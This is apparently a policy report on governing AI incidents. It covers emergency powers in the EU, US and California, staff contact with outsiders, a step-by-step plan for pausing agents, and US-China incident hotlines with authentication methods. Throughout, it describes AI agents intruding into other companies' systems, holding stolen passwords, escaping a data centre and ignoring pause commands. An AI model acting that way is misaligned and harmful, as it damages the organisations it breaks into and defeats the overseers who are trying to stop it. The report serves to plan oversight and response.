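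In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An inquiry after the event can reasonably take months, so this is weak evidence of how quickly the Commission would act in an emergency. A harder problem is that withdrawal takes a model off the market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

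#### American federal and state authorities

No American federal law appears to give an official the express power to order a developer to stop a model. The government would have to adapt laws written for other emergencies.

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close radio stations in a proclaimed national emergency, and wire communication facilities during war or the threat of war. Congress wrote it for radio and telephone companies. Lawyers have argued for years over whether it would cover the internet, and applying it to a data centre full of AI agents would be harder still to justify. A shutdown order might also cut off the people trying to repair the damage.

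The 1977 sanctions law lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury already uses it against foreign hackers. It could help if a foreign group stole a model and ran it on rented American machines, but it fits poorly when an American company's AI agents escape from an American data centre.

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. This speed makes it the most practical compulsory power against a single developer, but the government still needs available lawyers, sworn evidence and a legal claim. Courts can also approve direct action on hacked machines. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to remove attackers' software from hundreds of Microsoft email servers in the United States without first telling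 their owners.

California's governor can commandeer private property in a declared state of emergency, although nobody has tried to use this power to stop an AI model. The state's AI law, SB 53, relies on fines. A state order would also be hard to enforce on machines outside California.

None of these powers is likely to work as quickly as a telephone call from an official the developer knows. The call would only be a request, but a developer that understood the danger would have strong reasons to agree. Compulsion matters when the developer disputes the evidence, cannot be reached or is causing the danger on purpose.

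### May staff speak to outsiders?

An engineer with good evidence may not know whether the company allows them to call a regulator, a victim or an outside evaluator. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers shows how unclear this can be, even for staff who work with outsiders.

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also gives the researchers' account. Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied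 that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both accounts could be partly true, if the job required contact with METR and the researchers shared something the policies did not allow. Either way, an engineer who has read about the case may decide during an emergency that calling an outsider is too risky. The researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

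Whistleblower laws offer limited help. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to punish staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting certain dangers to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators or victims among those it protects. The danger must also be connected to a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, or the developer must have broken the law, so a report of two stolen passwords might not qualify. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further, because it can protect a person who goes public about a breach of EU law that may pose an imminent danger.

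These laws mostly provide a remedy after an employer has punished somebody, so the company has to tell engineers in advance which calls are allowed. It also has legitimate interests to protect, including customers' data, trade secrets and the secrecy of a response that the agents might discover. A workable rule would list the outside contacts staff may alert without permission and the facts staff may share: what happened, which systems are in danger and whom to call back. Lawyers could restrict further details but not forbid the first call. OpenAI and METR could do the same for evaluators by writing down, before an investigation begins, who may discuss what.

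### The case against broad emergency powers

If a government could stop any model at once, officials could use that power against a model that embarrassed a minister as quickly as against a dangerous one. They could also threaten a shutdown to extract favours from a developer, without ever issuing an order that a court could review.

Internet shutdowns show how such powers spread. Indian authorities have repeatedly cut off mobile internet to prevent unrest, and residents of Kashmir went without fast mobile service for about 18 months from August 2019. India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders. Later rules limited each order to 15 days, but authorities could issue a new one when it expired.

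A well-meaning official can also act too early. The public will blame the official for a disaster that a shutdown might have prevented, while the harm from an unnecessary shutdown is spread among thousands of pharmacies, offices and patients. Officials who expect blame only for failing to act will tend to order unnecessary shutdowns. Some may instead wait too long if the developer is a large employer or a political ally.

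The strongest reply is that governments can still act if no new power is created. In a frightening incident, a president would probably use the broad laws of 1934 and 1977, whose limits nobody has tested for AI. A narrow power with clear conditions could be less dangerous than improvising under those laws.

Such a power should cover named machines or models, require written reasons, and expire unless renewed. For example, an agency's duty officer might be able to order a pause for 12 hours but need a judge's approval for anything longer. Renewal should require new evidence. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, so an expiry date is a weak safeguard when the same person can extend it with a signature. The government should also publish each order once secrecy no longer protects anyone, and compensate people it harmed by mistake.

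### The 02:00 case, step by step

In the hypothetical case of the agents that hold a hospital supplier's passwords, the developer could assign the decisions as follows.

| Step | Who may take it | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agents at both cloud providers and save their logs | The engineer alone, if customers' work is not affected | Nothing; the evidence already meets a written condition |
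| Alert the supplier | The duty officer, or the engineer if nobody answers within five minutes | A check of the supplier's number |
| Ask both cloud providers to stop machines that ignore the pause | The duty officer | A list of those machines and of what else runs on them |
| Cancel the two passwords | The supplier's night operator | A call back to the developer, if it is quick |
| Order the providers to stop machines that serve other customers | Two key holders | Evidence that the agents are still active there |
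| Withdraw the model everywhere | Two executives, or their named deputies | Signs that the problem affects more than these agents |
| Warn patients | The health authority | A danger that patients can do something about |
| Restart the agents | A senior person who did not order the pause | Independent evidence, and the supplier's confirmation that it has cancelled the passwords |

The plan needs the five-minute limit so that it does not depend on one officer's telephone. If the engineer has to send the alert, the supplier's software will reject it unless the engineer's own key is authorized to send it.

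The engineer should also hand over the telephone calls as soon as the duty officer answers. Investigating the agents and warning the supplier are both urgent, and one person trying to do both could end up like Kerr County's dispatchers, with an approved alert but no time to send it.

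## How would governments warn each other?

An AI incident can cross a border before anyone has identified its cause. Suppose the agents in the 02:00 case had also entered the supplier's branch in Shanghai. Chinese investigators might see American machines copying medical records and conclude that the United States was attacking. A call from the developer might not change their minds, so the American government would need a way to contact the Chinese government that same night and explain the incident. Governments have had emergency links with each other for more than 60 years, and some of their experience with them has been discouraging.

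### A teleprinter in the Pentagon

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his reports home by commercial telegraph, and a bicycle messenger collected them. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August.

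The line connected teleprinters, which typed out incoming text. The American end was in the Pentagon. Each side wrote in its own language. The line's designers avoided voice because a leader speaking through an interpreter can easily be misheard. A written message gives translators exact words and the recipient time to think.

The main route was a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The backup was useful because a Danish bulldozer and a Finnish farmer's plough each cut the cable.

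The operators encrypted messages with paper tapes of random characters, using each tape only once. A machine combined each character of a message with the next one on the tape, and a machine at the other end reversed this with an identical tape. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered the copies through its embassy. The machines were a commercial Norwegian design, so neither side had to reveal how its own secret equipment worked.

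The operators also tested the line every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, often with passages from literature. If they kept to that schedule, they had sent about 33,000 tests by the line's first serious crisis in June 1967.

On 5 June 1967, as war began between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Johnson a message over the Moscow–Washington hotline. The two governments exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going only to investigate. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war. A channel for AI incidents would similarly let a government explain an alarming event before the other side misreads it.

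Two days later Kosygin used the same line that had carried the reassurance to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

### Routine notices

Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have also had Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices staffed day and night. The centers mostly exchange notices in fixed formats, such as a warning at least 24 hours before a long-range missile test. These notices don't require a president's decision and don't cause alarm.

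*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, recommends the centres' daily exchanges as a model because they keep a link working and familiar to its users. The exchanges also survived considerable hostility. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it stopped sending most notices about its nuclear forces but said it would continue to announce missile launches.

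In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents too. They also connected their national response teams and set up a telephone line between senior White House and Kremlin officials. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres' cyber route to complain about Russian interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny the interference.

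### Calls that nobody took

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island with 24 people aboard. American diplomats telephoned Chinese officials for hours without getting an answer. A direct line between the two presidents had existed since 1998, so the problem was not a lack of equipment.

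The US and Chinese defence ministries added their own hotline in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Chinese and American generals sometimes talk to each other. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, told Congress that the Chinese military asked on 31 December 2020 for a call with him, which took place on 8 January 2021. Eight days is reasonable for arranging a conversation between generals, but far too long for a warning about AI agents.

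Chinese officers probably stay silent partly because they lack the authority to answer. An officer who answers during a crisis may not know what the leadership wants to say, and could be punished for guessing. Chinese officials have also objected that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to patrol near China, and so encourage more patrols. Steins describes a Chinese paper on nuclear risk that supports better communication only after security conditions have improved, which he considers a way of using silence as pressure. The Chinese objection has some force for patrols, which the United States could reduce, but is much weaker for AI accidents, which neither government wants.

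| Link | Everyday traffic | What the recipient had to do in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington line | A test every hour | Print and translate a message |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Routine notices | Acknowledge a standard form |
| US–China leaders' and defence lines | Little, mostly arranged calls | Agree to a conversation |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Soviet Union and the United States built their line just after coming close to nuclear war, and both leaders wanted it to work. But the last column suggests a practical improvement. A warning only has to arrive, so governments could let a duty officer confirm receipt while leaders decide whether to reply. China could then refuse to talk, as it did in 2023, and still know that the agents in its supplier's network had escaped by accident.

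### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with Chinese officials in New York the weekend before President Xi Jinping's state visit. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

The White House announced the result late on 25 September and the Chinese government on the 26th. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese government used nearly the same words but with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", although the Chinese statement does not use it. The different terms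 probably matter little, but the two governments will need to mean the same thing by "incident", which neither statement defines.

The statements also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House said the next session would be "by November", while *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, said "in November". Separately, the US and Chinese militaries are to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

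On 10 November Bessent said that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He wanted the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he described the channel as a way for each government to notify the other swiftly of serious incidents involving its own models.

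That last phrase could leave a large gap. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights and criminals run a copy in Germany, the Chinese government may be unable to see what the copy does. The United States might detect it first, but the incident would not involve an American model. It would be better for either government to warn the other whenever it has evidence, whoever made the model.

### What Shenzhen added

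Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention any progress on the incident channel.

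The military principle could help a little in an incident. If a government has promised that no machine may start a major operation alone, it can more plausibly describe an autonomous intrusion as an accident. But the promise does not establish a way for the governments to contact each other, and neither side has explained how the other could check that it is being kept.

The leaders also described different aims. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Neither government appears to have announced since the meeting that the channel is open. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

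| Question | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|
| What is the channel for? | Prompt warnings of serious AI incidents |
| What counts as serious? | No definition or examples |
| Who answers it, and do they answer at night? | Nothing |
| How soon must a government send or acknowledge a warning? | No deadline, although Bessent expects warnings to be prompt |
| How will the recipient check that a message is genuine? | Nothing |
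| What should the recipient do next? | Nothing |

Some of this should stay secret, such as the telephone numbers and authentication details. But publishing the definition of a serious incident would do little harm, and developers need it to know what to report. Governments could reasonably start with the list of incidents that Gomez, Harré and colleagues would escalate before anyone had confirmed harm, which includes a developer's loss of control.

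It also matters which part of government runs the channel. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators can reach agreements, as they have here, but they do not usually staff an office overnight. A channel attached to trade talks could also stop working if the talks stop. China suspended several military and climate contacts with the United States in August 2022 because a senior American politician visited Taiwan. An office that only exchanges notices, like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, would be easier to keep out of such disputes.

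### Is the channel worth building?

Christian Ruhl studied hotlines for Founders Pledge, which advises donors, and has argued that better crisis lines are a neglected way to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The evidence comes from a handful of crises, and nobody can know how the 1967 war would have gone without the teleprinter. Still, a line costs very little compared with the harm from even one mistaken retaliation.

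Kelly and colleagues, also of the Institute for Security and Technology, recommend in their title that the two capitals develop "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. History supports them, since the links that carried regular traffic were also the ones that worked under pressure. The AI channel could carry weekly tests, notices of large exercises and reports of minor incidents that are already public. At an event in October, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar suggestion, which was to begin with "selective sharing" of limited information and add to it gradually, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for a way to discuss fast-moving incidents that may be crossing borders.

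Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. An alert is not governance, because the recipient can ignore it. But his concern is partly reasonable, because a government that receives a warning will want to know how the model escaped, and it could soon ask about trade secrets or demand inspections. Governments could limit this by agreeing on the few facts that a warning must contain and leaving everything else voluntary.

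James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience that arms control is the wrong framework for AI at this stage. He said the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations would need. This is an argument against trying to limit models by treaty soon, but it has less bearing on a warning channel, since the 1963 US-Soviet hotline agreement did not limit any weapons.

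### Would either government admit a failure?

A government that reports an escaped model embarrasses itself and one of its most valuable companies, and tells a rival where its engineers are busy. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for almost three days, and spoke only after monitors at a Swedish power station detected the radiation.

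A government has more reason to send a warning when the other side will notice the accident anyway. If Chinese investigators have already found American machines in a hospital supplier's network, silence from Washington looks like guilt. A government is therefore most likely to warn about an accident that has reached the other country, and least likely to report one it believes it has contained at home. The channel would still prevent some retaliation, but it would provide few early lessons about dangerous models.

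The American government may also not know about an incident in time to send a warning. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while China allows one hour when critical infrastructure is affected. The Chinese government could therefore learn of an attack on a Chinese hospital long before the American government learns that an American company's agents did it. For the channel to work, the United States would need to require developers to tell a named federal office immediately when their agents enter a foreign system.

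Passing every warning through both governments would also be slow. The supplier's branch in Shanghai would hear from the developer only after five handovers: to an American agency, to the channel's American office, to its Chinese counterpart, to China's national response team and finally to the supplier. If each handover took 40 minutes, the warning would take three hours and 20 minutes to arrive. If each had a 90% chance of working, the warning would get through only 59% of the time.

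The developer should therefore warn the Shanghai branch directly, or through the two national response teams. At the same time, one government would use the governments' channel to tell the other whose agents they are, that nobody ordered the intrusion, and who is in charge of stopping it.

### Checking a message from a rival

The United States and China are unlikely to agree on a trusted body to keep a directory of their keys, as two companies could, and neither would install a device the other had built. Each side can instead exchange keys through its embassy, as Washington and Moscow did for their 1963 hotline, and build its own equipment from a published design.

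Digital signatures would work on such a line, but if a government signed the statement "we have lost control of a model", the recipient could prove to anyone who had sent it. A message authentication code avoids this because the two governments share the key, so either could have produced the code. This would make an honest warning a little less risky to send.

The paper tapes of 1963 kept messages secret but gave no way to tell whether anyone had altered them. Anyone who controlled the cable and guessed a message's wording could have changed selected letters without knowing what was on the tape. A one-time authentication code would prevent that. For each message, the embassies deliver two secret numbers, *a* and *b*. The sender turns the text into a number *m*, calculates *a* × *m* + *b*, divides by an agreed prime number and keeps the remainder.

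Suppose the prime is 97, *a* is 12, *b* is 30 and *m* is 45. Multiplying *a* by *m* and adding *b* gives 570. Dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 85, which the sender attaches to the message. The recipient repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. A forger who wants to change 45 to 46 must add *a* to the 85, but all 97 possible values of *a* fit what the forger has seen, so a guess has a one in 97 chance of succeeding. With a 39-digit prime, a guess has almost no chance. The method does not depend on any problem being hard to solve, so discoveries like those of 2026 could not weaken it. Longer texts need a slightly more complicated formula, and someone has to keep delivering fresh numbers.

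If each government suspects that the other's numbers are not really random, both can supply a list, add the two together, and keep the remainder after dividing by the prime. Outsiders cannot predict the result as long as one of the lists is random and secret.

A message could also carry malicious software, so the receiving computer should accept only short plain text and have no connection to any other network. No AI system should have access to that computer, even to translate. Steins suggests agreed codes for standard messages such as "No launch detected". If there were also a code for "These are our agents, no one ordered this, and we are stopping them", tired translators would not have to choose the words themselves.

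Steins also recommends checking senders' fingerprints, irises or voices, though he rates voices as the easiest to misuse. These checks can stop a thief from using the sender's terminal. They give a rival government much less assurance, because it would have to trust a scanner in a foreign ministry or hold the biometric records of foreign officials.

### When a genuine message may be a lie

American and Russian forces in Syria had a communication line to avoid clashes with each other. Steins writes that Russia began to use it for vague threats, and that the two sides came to doubt each other's messages. He describes a clash in which Russia warned the Americans to leave a position, misread their refusal and attacked, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded.

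In February 2018, an armed force approached American troops near Khasham in Syria. Jim Mattis, then the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the Russian command had assured the Americans that the force was not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then destroyed much of it, and many of the dead were Russian mercenaries. Nobody doubted that the assurance came from the Russian command, but the officers may have lied, or they may not have controlled the mercenaries. In an AI incident, officials could also pass on a developer's false account, believing it to be true.

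An invented calculation shows how much a bare assurance is worth. Suppose Chinese analysts think it equally likely that the intrusion in Shanghai is an accident or an attack. They expect Washington to send a message calling it an accident in 80% of real accidents, and also in 40% of attacks, as a cover story. After the message arrives, the chance of an accident is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67, or 67%

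Perfect authentication would not raise this figure, because the liar in the example really is the American government.

Now suppose the message also lists every machine the agents are using and gives a time at which they will all stop. The analysts can watch the traffic and see whether it does. They expect such a message in 70% of accidents but in only 5% of attacks, because an attacker would be giving up the operation:

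(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.93, or 93%

Warnings are therefore most convincing when a sender would have to give up something valuable to fake them. A patient attacker could still sacrifice a minor operation to protect a bigger one. An honest government may also be unable to stop agents that run on stolen weights, in which case it could offer other details that China can check, such as which accounts the agents hold.

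The recipient also has to know what to do with such a message. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to an EconoTimes summary, that the two countries lack a shared understanding of when to give notice and how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Joint exercises would help more than a longer agreement, because officials could practise with an invented incident and find out whether each side had understood the other's message.

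### CATALINK, a shared network

The Institute for Security and Technology has been developing CATALINK, a communication system that several nuclear-armed states could share alongside their existing hotlines. Leaders would exchange text messages on simple devices. The design is open, so each government can inspect it and build its own. Steins describes the kind of network this would need, in which satellites, slow radio links and ground stations relay messages by whatever route still works, without depending on the internet or GPS.

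CATALINK is still in development, and no group of governments is known to use it. Much of its expense comes from having to survive a nuclear explosion, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. An AI incident is more likely to leave the electricity on but give governments reason to distrust their ordinary networks. In that situation, CATALINK's open design is more valuable than its hardened circuits, and governments could adopt the design alone sooner and more cheaply.

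Attackers can also study an open design, although secrecy would not protect it for long from a determined state. A more serious weakness would arise if every government ran the same program, because one flaw could disconnect them all at once. Each government should therefore write its own program to the common standard and keep an older link in service.

### Everyone else

Most countries are not part of the US–China channel, but their hospitals and companies are just as exposed to a major AI incident. The September agreement would not oblige the United States to tell Australia about another intrusion like the Medicare breach. A country that rents out computing power could also be the first to notice escaped AI agents, and its officials would need to know whom to call in Washington or Beijing.

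A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI worldwide, said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The American government has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all, so a new world body to govern it is unlikely soon.

The system for reporting nuclear accidents is a more modest precedent. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, governments had negotiated a convention that requires a country to notify others if an accident could spread radiation across borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps an emergency centre open at all hours, and member states name contact points that must always be reachable, which the agency tests in exercises. The agency cannot force a government to report an accident, but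 a government can warn 30 neighbours by contacting one office.

Until something similar exists for AI, the national cyber response teams are the best route. The United States and China could agree that whenever either sends an alert on their channel, it will also warn any third country whose systems appear in the evidence. Washington would then tell Australia about the next intrusion on the same night it told Beijing, provided the developer had told Washington.
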